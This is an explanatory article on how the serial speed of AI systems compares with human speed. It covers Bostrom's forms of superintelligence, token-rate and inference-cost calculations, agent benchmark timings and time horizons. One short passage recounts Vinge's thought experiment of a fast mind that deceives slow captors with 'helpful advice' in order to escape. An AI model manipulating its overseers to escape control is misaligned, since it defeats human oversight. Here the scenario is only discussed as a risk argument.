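# How the serial speed of AI systems relates to what they can do compared with humans

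## What serial speed is, and how it differs from numbers and quality

Serial speed is the rate at which one copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. People who write about the future of AI often express it as a multiple of human speed, such as ten, a hundred or ten thousand times. At 100 times human speed, a year of thinking takes a little under four days. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, includes the same calculation for an AI researcher whose insights have to come one after another.

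Even if a system thinks 100 times faster than a person, what it can do also depends on how good its thinking is and how many copies of it are running. It depends, too, on whether the work includes waits that thinking can't shorten, such as a week for a cell culture to grow.

### Tokens and agents

Most current AI systems of this kind run on a language model, a program that continues a text. The model works in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. It processes all the text so far, computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that "reasons" before it answers generates working notes in the same way, then an answer that depends on them. The process is serial because the model cannot pick the thousandth token before it has picked the nine hundredth.

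An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. Software gives the model a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line. When the model writes a request for one, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. An agent therefore alternates between thinking and using tools. A faster model shortens the thinking but not the tool use, so software tests that take ten minutes to run will still take ten minutes.

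### Copies, quality and the capability profile

According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), more computing power can speed up a machine's thinking in two ways. Engineers can use it to run a sequence of steps faster (depth) or to run more steps at the same time (breadth). Serial speed is a matter of depth. The simplest kind of breadth is running several copies of a system at once, and N below is the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can duplicate a system together with its memory, so that every copy starts with the same accumulated experience, and can pause copies and resume them on demand. A firm can't duplicate an experienced engineer this way.

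Quality is how good each step of thinking is, regardless of its speed. It determines which tasks a system can do at all. No single number captures it, because a system can be excellent at one task and very bad at a similar one. A system's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks, compared with the pattern in people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives such a profile. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the paper defines as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities.) The profile covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and each is worth 10 points out of 100. One of the ten is speed, meaning how quickly a system does simple things such as reading, copying text, doing basic arithmetic and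 reacting to a signal. OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 in total, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, but both got 3 out of 10 for speed. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both. Full marks for speed would have added only seven points to GPT-5's total.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The division into speed, numbers and quality comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he set out three forms that an intellect far beyond the human one might take:

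- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, in the wording of Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best at jobs that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, put it on the same forum.

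The definition of speed superintelligence assumes that the system can already do everything a human mind can do, and differs only in speed. Bostrom's own example, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), fits that assumption. It is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. (Four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years of thought without sleep, so the thesis is plausible.) In Bostrom's account, if a friend drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, though a fall from table height would last only a little over one hour of the emulation's time. The emulation would have the full range of human abilities and weaknesses, but a language model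 is not guaranteed to.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. It also gives an example of a small task where speed helps more than numbers. Someone running at ten times normal speed can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching for it at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. According to the guide, Bostrom uses the term "direct reach" for the idea that each form is good at different tasks to begin with. He argued that any of the forms could produce the others in the long run, though whether speed can turn into quality is disputed.

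Later definitions often mix speed, numbers and quality. Genewein and colleagues give a rough threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, in a tenth of the time or less. A system could miss that threshold because it is too slow, has too few copies or lacks ability, and the remedy would be different in each case.

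### Vinge's dog

The doubt about speed is older than Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human in kind and merely runs fast. He thought such a mind could still be dangerous. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the captors. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

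Vernor Vinge thought strong superhumanity required more than a faster mind. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously without changing anything else about it, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up. He observed that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak version, in which the mind is only faster.

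Four years later, in a mailing-list post titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, separated qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He wrote that speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence, and that an uploaded dog remains a dog however many millennia it lives through. Bostrom had proposed a way around this, in which twenty uploaded poodles carry out the steps of a clever program and outvote any dog that gets bored and makes a mistake. Sandberg replied that the intelligence would then belong to the whole arrangement and not to the poodles.

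### Four numbers that people call a speed-up

Vinge and Bostrom could treat speed as one quantity because they were imagining one mind with a faster clock. The speed of a real system at work could mean any of at least four quantities.

| Figure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Serial speed-up (S) | How many times faster than a person the system does the same chain of thinking |
| Task speed-up | A person's time on a task divided by the AI system's time on it, when both reach the same standard |
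| Labour multiplier | Copies times serial speed-up (N × S), the number of human workers whose hours the system supplies |
| Progress speed-up | How many times sooner a whole project finishes, waiting included |

The serial speed-up compares how quickly an AI system and a human carry out equivalent steps. The task speed-up is based on wall-clock time, the time that passes in the outside world, so it includes the time the system spends on wrong approaches and waiting for tools. If the system never reaches the standard, the task speed-up is undefined rather than low.

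The labour multiplier is the same for one copy running at 100 times human speed and 100 copies running at human speed. Treating these as equivalent is sometimes fair and sometimes badly wrong, as the search for a single fact shows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, separate speed from the number of copies by imagining AI companies that differ in workforce, serial time and computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* instead measures labour by its usefulness, defining an acceleration of Y as help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run Y times faster. The post adds that a fivefold acceleration of labour need not make research go five times faster, because the figure covers only labour.

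An estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how far labour and progress can diverge. Its simple model links a roughly 1,000-fold increase in AI research effort to more than a century of technological progress in a decade. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of a little over 10, but either figure could be called the speed-up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, involves the same distinction. The interviewers described AI workers that do the same tasks as a human employee 30 times faster, which is a task speed-up. They then asked each researcher how much sooner a real project from their own past would have finished with such workers, which is a progress speed-up.

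Mixing up the figures can produce disagreements that are hard to pin down. The AI company Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity uplift among its staff from its model Mythos, and estimated that doubling its overall progress in this way would take an uplift about ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that if "productivity uplift" means something like employees who think and work faster, a fortyfold uplift should far more than double progress. If it means something else, such as the amount of code each employee writes, Anthropic's estimate could be right.

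### One system, four figures

Suppose a plant-breeding institute wants to know which of its wheat varieties can tolerate salty soil. With human staff, the project takes 20 months. The wheat needs five of those months to grow, and the other 15 go on desk work, which consists of reading, planning, programming, analysis and writing up. The institute then gets an AI system with a serial speed-up of 100, meaning that it does any given chain of thinking 100 times faster than a member of staff, and runs 50 copies of it.

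One of the desk tasks is writing a program to analyse the growth measurements. A member of staff needs 50 hours for it, 49 thinking and typing and one waiting for test runs. At 100 times the speed, the system could do the same 49 hours of work in about half an hour, but it tries some unproductive approaches that the person would have avoided, so it takes an hour. The test runs still take an hour. The system therefore finishes in two hours instead of 50, a task speed-up of 25.

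The labour multiplier is 50 times 100, or 5,000. (That is hour for hour. Staff go home at night and the copies do not, so over a calendar week the figure would be about four times higher again.)

Now suppose all the desk work speeds up by the same factor of 25. The 15 months of desk work shrink to about 18 days, the wheat still takes five months, and the project finishes in 5.6 months instead of 20. The progress speed-up is 3.6, even though labour has increased 5,000-fold. Sharing the desk work among the 50 copies could shorten the 18 days, but not the five months for the wheat.

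Now suppose the system cannot do one part of the desk work to the institute's standard at any speed. This part is deciding from photographs which plants had salt damage and which had a fungus, and it takes a member of staff a month, as before. That job has no task speed-up. The project now takes a little over six and a half months, and the progress speed-up drops to about 3, although the serial speed-up is still 100.

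## What sets the speed at which an AI system thinks

In the wheat institute example, the system's 100-fold advantage in thinking speed over the staff was an assumption. For real systems, people have often estimated the advantage by comparing computer chips with neurons. Neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times a second (1 to 100 Hz). A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, has a clock that ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz). By this measure, the chip is ten million to a billion times faster.

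Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that this ratio is misleading because nothing useful happens in one tick. On an A100, a GPU made by Nvidia, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Language models mainly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and even the smallest such multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A commenter on the post added that the gap between two firings of a neuron also isn't the time a brain needs for a useful piece of thinking.

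### Erdil's calculation

Erdil instead estimated the speed from the multiplications. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in sequence, so it has to do about 200 in a row to produce one token. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds, so 200 of them take about 20 milliseconds, which gives about 50 tokens a second.

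That is the rate for a single chain of text. The chip can work on many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which increases the number of copies running but not the serial speed of each.

The calculation described the hardware of its time, and the 100 microseconds was partly an economic choice. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take less than a millisecond, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

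Erdil also made the stronger claim that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The argument rests on a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. A leading model needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so hardware with the brain's estimated computing power could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A commenter objected that this measures the brain's internal activity rather than its output. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a developer writes. In later replies Erdil agreed that AI systems can think faster than people, but not ten million times faster, and maintained that a comparison should account for the quality of the thinking. The commenter's argument is stronger if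 only serial speed is being compared.

Other replies discussed the limits of hardware speed. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving each of the 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3.5 its own multiplying circuit. The engineer estimated that this hardware could run a network one to two million times faster than a brain, using as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. Erdil replied that a network with 10^15 such circuits on one chip would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer answered that a designer would spread the circuits over some 10,000 linked chips, but conceded that slower chips shared by many users earn more from the same silicon.

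Another commenter compared power density: a modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Extra power usually allows a faster clock, so if someone worked out how to run a brain's computations in silicon, they could probably run them much faster than a brain does. These arguments concern what physics permits, and they don't give a token rate for any chip on sale.

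### What makes a model faster or slower

A year later, *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presented a more detailed calculation, which modelled the cost and speed of inference (running a trained model). A simple version of the calculation gave speeds within about a factor of two of those that commercial providers using Nvidia chips had reached in 2024.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can produce tokens, because for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip reads at most 3,300 gigabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes at least 21 milliseconds. A single chip that reads the model once per token therefore can't exceed about 47 tokens a second.

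When a chip handles several requests at once, it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. The time per token therefore depends on whichever takes longer, reading the parameters or doing the arithmetic for all the requests. On an H100, the two take equally long at about 300 requests. Extra requests barely slow the others until that point, after which each one adds to the time per token.

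Long texts change this, because for each new token the chips also have to read stored data about all the earlier text in that request. With Mistral Large 2, a 244-gigabyte model, a text of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of reading per request. When the chips process more than seven such requests at once, they spend more time reading this data than reading the model.

**Layers and the delay between chips.** An operator can split a model across several chips so that each reads only a part of it. The chips then have to combine their results about four times per layer, and this takes longer the more chips there are. Past a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower, even for an operator who doesn't care about cost. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, the simple version of the model puts the best number at 26 H100s and the top speed at 234 tokens a second. For large models,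 the shortest possible time per token is roughly

3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × delay between chips)^(2/3) × (time for one chip to read the whole model)^(1/3)

Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time by only about 20%, while halving the delay between chips cuts it by 37%. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time. Doubling the width of each layer adds about 60%, even though it adds more parameters than doubling the number of layers.

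**Speculative decoding** partly gets around the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same statistical distribution as text written by the large model alone. If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted and the drafts are five tokens long, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. In Erdil's fuller model, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a slightly higher cost per token.

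**Chips built for low latency.** Latency is the delay before a result arrives. Chips from the company Groq read memory about 24 times faster than an H100, but they ran the same models only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based service. That fits the formula, since the cube root of 24 is about 2.9.

Cerebras makes a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Er (2026) writes in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on the Cerebras blog, that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The parameters stay there, and the data for each token flows through the layers from one wafer to the next. Er says GPUs are slow because of limited memory bandwidth, whereas Erdil found that for short texts the delay between chips matters more. A wafer should help with both problems, because much of the traffic that would otherwise go between chips stays on one piece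 of silicon.

### The trade between speed, price and model size

For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil found that speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model 100 times larger runs about ten times slower. Starting from 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, this rule gives 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, which is consistent with the speeds achieved by the leading providers using Nvidia chips. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can be larger without slowing down as much.

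The price per token depends on how many requests share the hardware. In Erdil's model, each user gets 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens when Llama 3.1 405B runs on eight H100s and serves 58 requests at once. The fastest possible arrangement uses 48 chips for one request and reaches 122 tokens a second. At two dollars an hour per chip, this costs more than $200 per million tokens, over 150 times as much for twice the speed.

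Newer chips have increased serial speed only slowly. The modeled top speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, the next two generations.

AI companies now sell speed as a separate product. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* describes a series of such launches in the first half of 2026. Anthropic introduced a fast mode that runs its Opus model 2.5 times faster for a surcharge, and OpenAI introduced one that runs GPT-5.4 in Codex, its programming tool, 1.5 times faster.

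### Token rates late in 2026

The best independent figures come from the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models through the services that sell them. The table shows some of its measurements from the end of October 2026. The score is the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. The words in brackets show how much the model was set to reason before answering.

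| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Wait for first token | Time to finish a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 104 s | 110 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 644 s | 649 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | 80 | 4.7 s | 11 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 237 s | 244 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 51 | 58 | 3.8 s | 12 s |
| K2 Horizon 375B A23B | 18 | 681 | 2.3 s | 6 s |
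| Celeris-1 | none listed | 1,663 | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |

The most capable models write 60 to 100 tokens a second, less than twice Erdil's figure from early 2024, though they are far better than the models of that time. Some models write much faster, but most of them score far lower.

The main exception is a leading model on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, initially for a small group of customers. OpenAI calls this up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard rate of about 54 tokens a second. These figures are the company's own, and "up to" may mean that typical rates are lower. A newsletter, *The Sol Also Rises*, puts the ordinary fast modes much lower, at about 100 tokens a second for Codex and 150 for Claude Opus 4.8. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually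 fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reported that, six months before the Ultrafast announcement, OpenAI had put a specialised programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

### Token rates in human terms

A fast typist writes about one word a second. People speak at about two and a half words a second and read at four or five. A common rule of thumb is that a token of English is three-quarters of a word, so 80 tokens a second is about 60 words a second. (Erdil used a lower conversion, with 50 tokens making about 20 words.)

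Speed can also be measured in bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, carries only about 10 bits a second. A very fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. A token of about four letters therefore carries about four bits, so an AI system that generates 80 tokens a second produces about 320 bits a second.

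| Human rate | Model at 50 tokens/s | Model at 80 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing (1 word/s) | 38 times | 60 times | 560 times |
| Speaking (2.5 words/s) | 15 times | 24 times | 225 times |
| Reading (5 words/s) | 8 times | 12 times | 110 times |
| Zheng and Meister (10 bits/s) | 20 times | 32 times | 300 times |

The same model can therefore be 12 or 60 times faster than a person, depending on the human activity used for comparison. None of the rows measures human thinking directly, because much thought is never put into words. The row for speaking is probably the closest to silent reasoning in sentences.

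A language model reads much faster still, because it can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel. By Erdil's formulas, a model the size of Llama 3 70B, running on eight H100s at half their peak rate, would read a 90,000-word book in about nine seconds. A person reading 300 words a minute would need five hours, or about 2,000 times as long. Bostrom's emulation could read that fast only by running its whole mind faster, because a human mind reads in sequence.

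### Hidden notes and tool calls

Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting writes 97 tokens a second, but takes 649 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer. That is a little over half a word a second, which is slower than the typist. The model spends nearly all of that time on reasoning that the user doesn't see. If it writes its reasoning at the same rate as its answers, it produces about 62,000 tokens of reasoning, more than 100 times the length of the answer. At the low setting, the same model starts its answer in under five seconds.

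Suppose a water company wants a 375-word note explaining why one of its reservoirs lost more water in August than the others. A staff analyst spends twenty minutes thinking, four waiting for two database searches of two minutes each, and a little over six typing, or about half an hour in total. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces 19,000 tokens of hidden notes, about the number inferred from GPT-6 Astra's wait, and then a 500-token answer as good as the analyst's. It also has to run the same two searches.

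| Part of the work | Analyst | Model at 80 tokens/s | Model at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 20 min | 4 min | 25 s |
| Database searches | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Writing the note | 6 min | 6 s | under 1 s |
| Total | 30 min | 8 min | 4.4 min |
| Task speed-up | | just under 4 | about 7 |

The model types 60 times faster than the analyst but finishes less than four times sooner. Its thinking is only five times faster, because it writes so many notes. If the analyst's 20 minutes of thought amounted to 3,000 words of inner speech, or 4,000 tokens, the model used nearly five times as many steps to reach the same conclusion, which reduces its 24-fold speed advantage over speech to about fivefold. Hardware that is more than nine times faster speeds up the thinking by the same factor but doesn't quite halve the total time, because the searches take as long as before.

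An agent goes through this cycle many times, and each call to the model has to wait for the previous one to finish, as Journal du Net points out. Even at the medium setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 3.8 seconds to begin an answer, so 40 calls in a row add up to about two and a half minutes of waiting for first tokens. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had switched its headline comparisons from tokens per second to minutes per task. The most capable model listed, Claude Fable 5.2 at the maximum setting, averaged 41.5 minutes per task.

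Cerebras's own tests of Ultrafast show a similar gap between token rate and finishing time. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, seven times as fast as Claude Fable 5, although it writes tokens 11 times as fast. The two models may have written different amounts, so the comparison doesn't measure hardware alone.

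A cleaner test compared the standard and Ultrafast services for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional office work. Ultrafast generated tokens up to 14 times as fast and finished the work 5.6 times as fast. If the full factor of 14 applied throughout, about 12% of the standard service's time was spent on things other than writing tokens. That 12% would keep the overall speedup below about ninefold even if the model wrote its tokens instantly.

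## Why the speed-up differs from task to task

An ordinary language model handles text roughly 8 to 60 times faster than a person types, speaks or reads. On other tasks the ratio can be billions of times larger, or less than one.

Erdil gave the best-known contrast in the discussion under his 2024 post on clock speeds. He estimated that computers are at least 10 billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit integers (whole numbers of up to ten digits) and about 20 times faster at writing text. A simple calculation supports the first estimate. A person needs a few minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper and a processor needs about a billionth of a second, so the ratio is over 100 billion.

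Erdil attributed the difference to a trade-off between speed and generality. A system that does one narrow job can be very fast, but serial speed tends to fall as systems become more general. He said that if GPT-4 counts as a faster thinker than a person, then by the same reasoning a pocket calculator is a faster thinker than GPT-4, and he didn't find that a useful way to talk. A commenter accepted that the calculator was faster, but thought the natural comparison was on the harder tasks that both systems can do, where GPT-4 was about 100 times faster than people. That comparison still gives a separate figure for each class of tasks, and it can't be made for tasks that only people can do.

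### Operating a computer through its screen

A computer-use agent works with ordinary software the way a person does. It receives a picture of the screen, chooses a click or some keystrokes, then receives a new picture. Most people find this easy, but AI systems have often been much slower at it than people are.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two then-leading agents. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate takes a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. The task speed-up was therefore below 0.04. Nearly all the time went on calls to large models, which planned each step and then checked it. Each request also contained the history of all previous steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Even the best of the 16 agents whose records they examined used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.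 There was a similar gap in a long video game in 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took hundreds of hours to finish Pokémon Blue, which people usually finish in about thirty.

The fastest agents have since caught up with humans on short computer tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran current models on 50 tasks from the same benchmark, OSWorld, using identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting scored 90.8% and took an average of 90 seconds per task. In the original *OSWorld* paper (2024), computer science students who hadn't used the software before took a median of 112 seconds and got 72% of the tasks right.

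Dividing the human time by the agent's gives a speed-up of about 1.25, but the two figures aren't closely comparable. The human time is a median over 369 tasks and the agent's is a mean over 50, and both include failed attempts. Some tasks took people 15 minutes or more, so the human mean must be well above the median, and a ratio of means over the same tasks would probably be higher. But someone who knew the software would have been quicker than the students, which would lower the ratio.

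The ratio was larger on longer work. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra at its high setting on 52 of them. It took about 15 minutes per task, about six times faster than a person, and scored 75%. That score includes partial credit. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent earned 54.8% in partial credit but finished only 20.6% of the tasks, so Astra probably left a good share unfinished too.

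| Work | Person | AI system | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-spacing two paragraphs | under 30 s | 12 min (2025 agent) | below 0.04 |
| OSWorld tasks | 112 s | 444 s (Kimi K3, max) | 0.25 |
| OSWorld tasks | 112 s | 90 s (GPT-6 Astra, low) | 1.25 |
| OSWorld 2.0 tasks | 1.6 h | 15 min (GPT-6 Astra, high) | 6, with many tasks probably unfinished |

Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, scored about as well as Astra on OSWorld but took nearly five times as long, partly because it wrote over six times as many tokens.

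Too little reasoning can also make an agent slow. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, it generated more than twice as many tokens but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

A more responsive computer didn't help either. The team cut the time Astra spent waiting for the computer from about 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, but the average task took 10 seconds longer. Screenshots now arrived before menus and dialogs had opened, so Astra had to look again.

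### Tasks with no ratio

In *OSExpert* (2026), another test of computer use, agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview spent four to six minutes on tasks that the experts finished in under a minute, and it failed nearly all of them. Its task speed-up is undefined because those times are for failed attempts.

An average speed-up leaves out any task for which the speed-up ratio is undefined. Suppose a museum preparing an exhibition has five jobs that it could give to a curator or to an AI system.

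| Job | Curator | AI system | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the wall labels into French | 10 h | 3 min | 200 |
| Draft the visitor guide | 8 h | 24 min | 20 |
| Fill in the lenders' online loan forms | 2 h | 4 h | 0.5 |
| Find new damage in photographs of the objects | 6 h | never good enough | undefined |
| Plan the layout of the rooms | 14 h | never good enough | undefined |

The average of the three ratios is 73.5, which the museum might quote as the system's speed-up. Those three jobs take the curator 20 hours in total and the system about four and a half, a ratio of 4.5. If the museum gives the system the first two jobs and the curator the rest, the curator's work falls from 40 hours to 22, and the exhibition is ready 1.8 times sooner. The median of all five ratios is 0.5 if an undefined ratio counts as lower than any number.

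The average speed-up can fall when the system improves. Suppose an update lets it find the damage in 12 hours, at half the curator's speed. The system can now do four jobs instead of three, but the average drops from 73.5 to 55.

Repeated attempts solve the problem if failures are random, but not if the agent fails the same tasks each time. With random failures, an agent that takes ten minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time would need 20 minutes on average, provided someone could tell when it had succeeded. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, it mostly failed the same tasks each time. It got full marks in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two, and in none on the other six. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved only from 87.2% to 88%.

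The share of tasks that agents fail, and that a speed-up therefore leaves out, depends on the platform. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and people on the same kinds of long tasks on desktop computers, phones and the web. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% on average, against 77.3% for people. Three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best result on iPhone software was 41.7%, 33.5 percentage points below the human result. A speed-up calculated only from completed tasks would therefore leave out more than half of the iPhone tasks.

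### Is AI always faster once it can do a task?

A commenter on Erdil's post claimed that whenever people have got AI to do a task at all, it has done the task far faster than humans, and cited arithmetic, text and pictures as examples. Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary PCs were weaker. Erdil argued that they could have played at the level of the top humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time per move.

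He also called the claim a tautology, because people only say that AI can do a task once it beats the best humans at it. When Go programs played like decent amateurs, nobody called them superhuman but very slow, although they might have played at a superhuman level with enough time per move.

Another commenter denied that the claim was a tautology but doubted the chess example, because a 1997 PC might have had 16 megabytes of memory, and extra time helps a program little once it runs out of memory. The same commenter said that people gained more than programs from very long time limits, as in correspondence chess. A third participant tried to state the claim precisely and kept getting trivial results. If "able" covers any program that would succeed given unlimited time, slow superhuman chess has existed since someone first wrote down a complete search of possible moves. If the claim allows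 twenty years for improvement, it was almost bound to hold, because computers became orders of magnitude faster in that time.

Erdil's criticism of the loose version is fair, but he also suggested a version that evidence could refute. In that version, the computing power AI needs to match top humans falls steeply, so AI quickly goes from being much slower than people to being much faster.

Computer use is a good test of both versions. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents on tasks that included setting up a restricted user account. Both agents succeeded, but one took over 40 minutes and the other almost twice as long. This is evidence against the claim that AI is always far faster once it can do a task. About fifteen months later, Astra needed a minute and a half for a typical OSWorld task. This was partly because it finished in about six rounds of actions, while the older agents had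 needed 50 or more to set up the user account. The improvement fits the idea of a quick transition, but so far agents have only roughly matched human speed on short tasks.

Another participant proposed a weaker thesis, that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level on a task, it can be run significantly faster than a human. This is more plausible, because operators can often buy speed, as OpenAI's Ultrafast service shows. But the thesis could hold even if operators chose not to pay for the extra speed.

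### Time horizons

The figure people quote most often about AI agents is the time horizon, which is given in hours and is easy to mistake for a speed. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and publishes their time horizons. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

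To find it, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. If the curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of that time, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, the chance is 80% on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

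The formula doesn't include the model's working time. The model could spend ten minutes or three days on a task that takes a person 12 hours and have the same horizon. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, so it gives a rough idea of how long tasks can get before the task speed-up disappears.

The 2026 time-horizon values are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show its limit.

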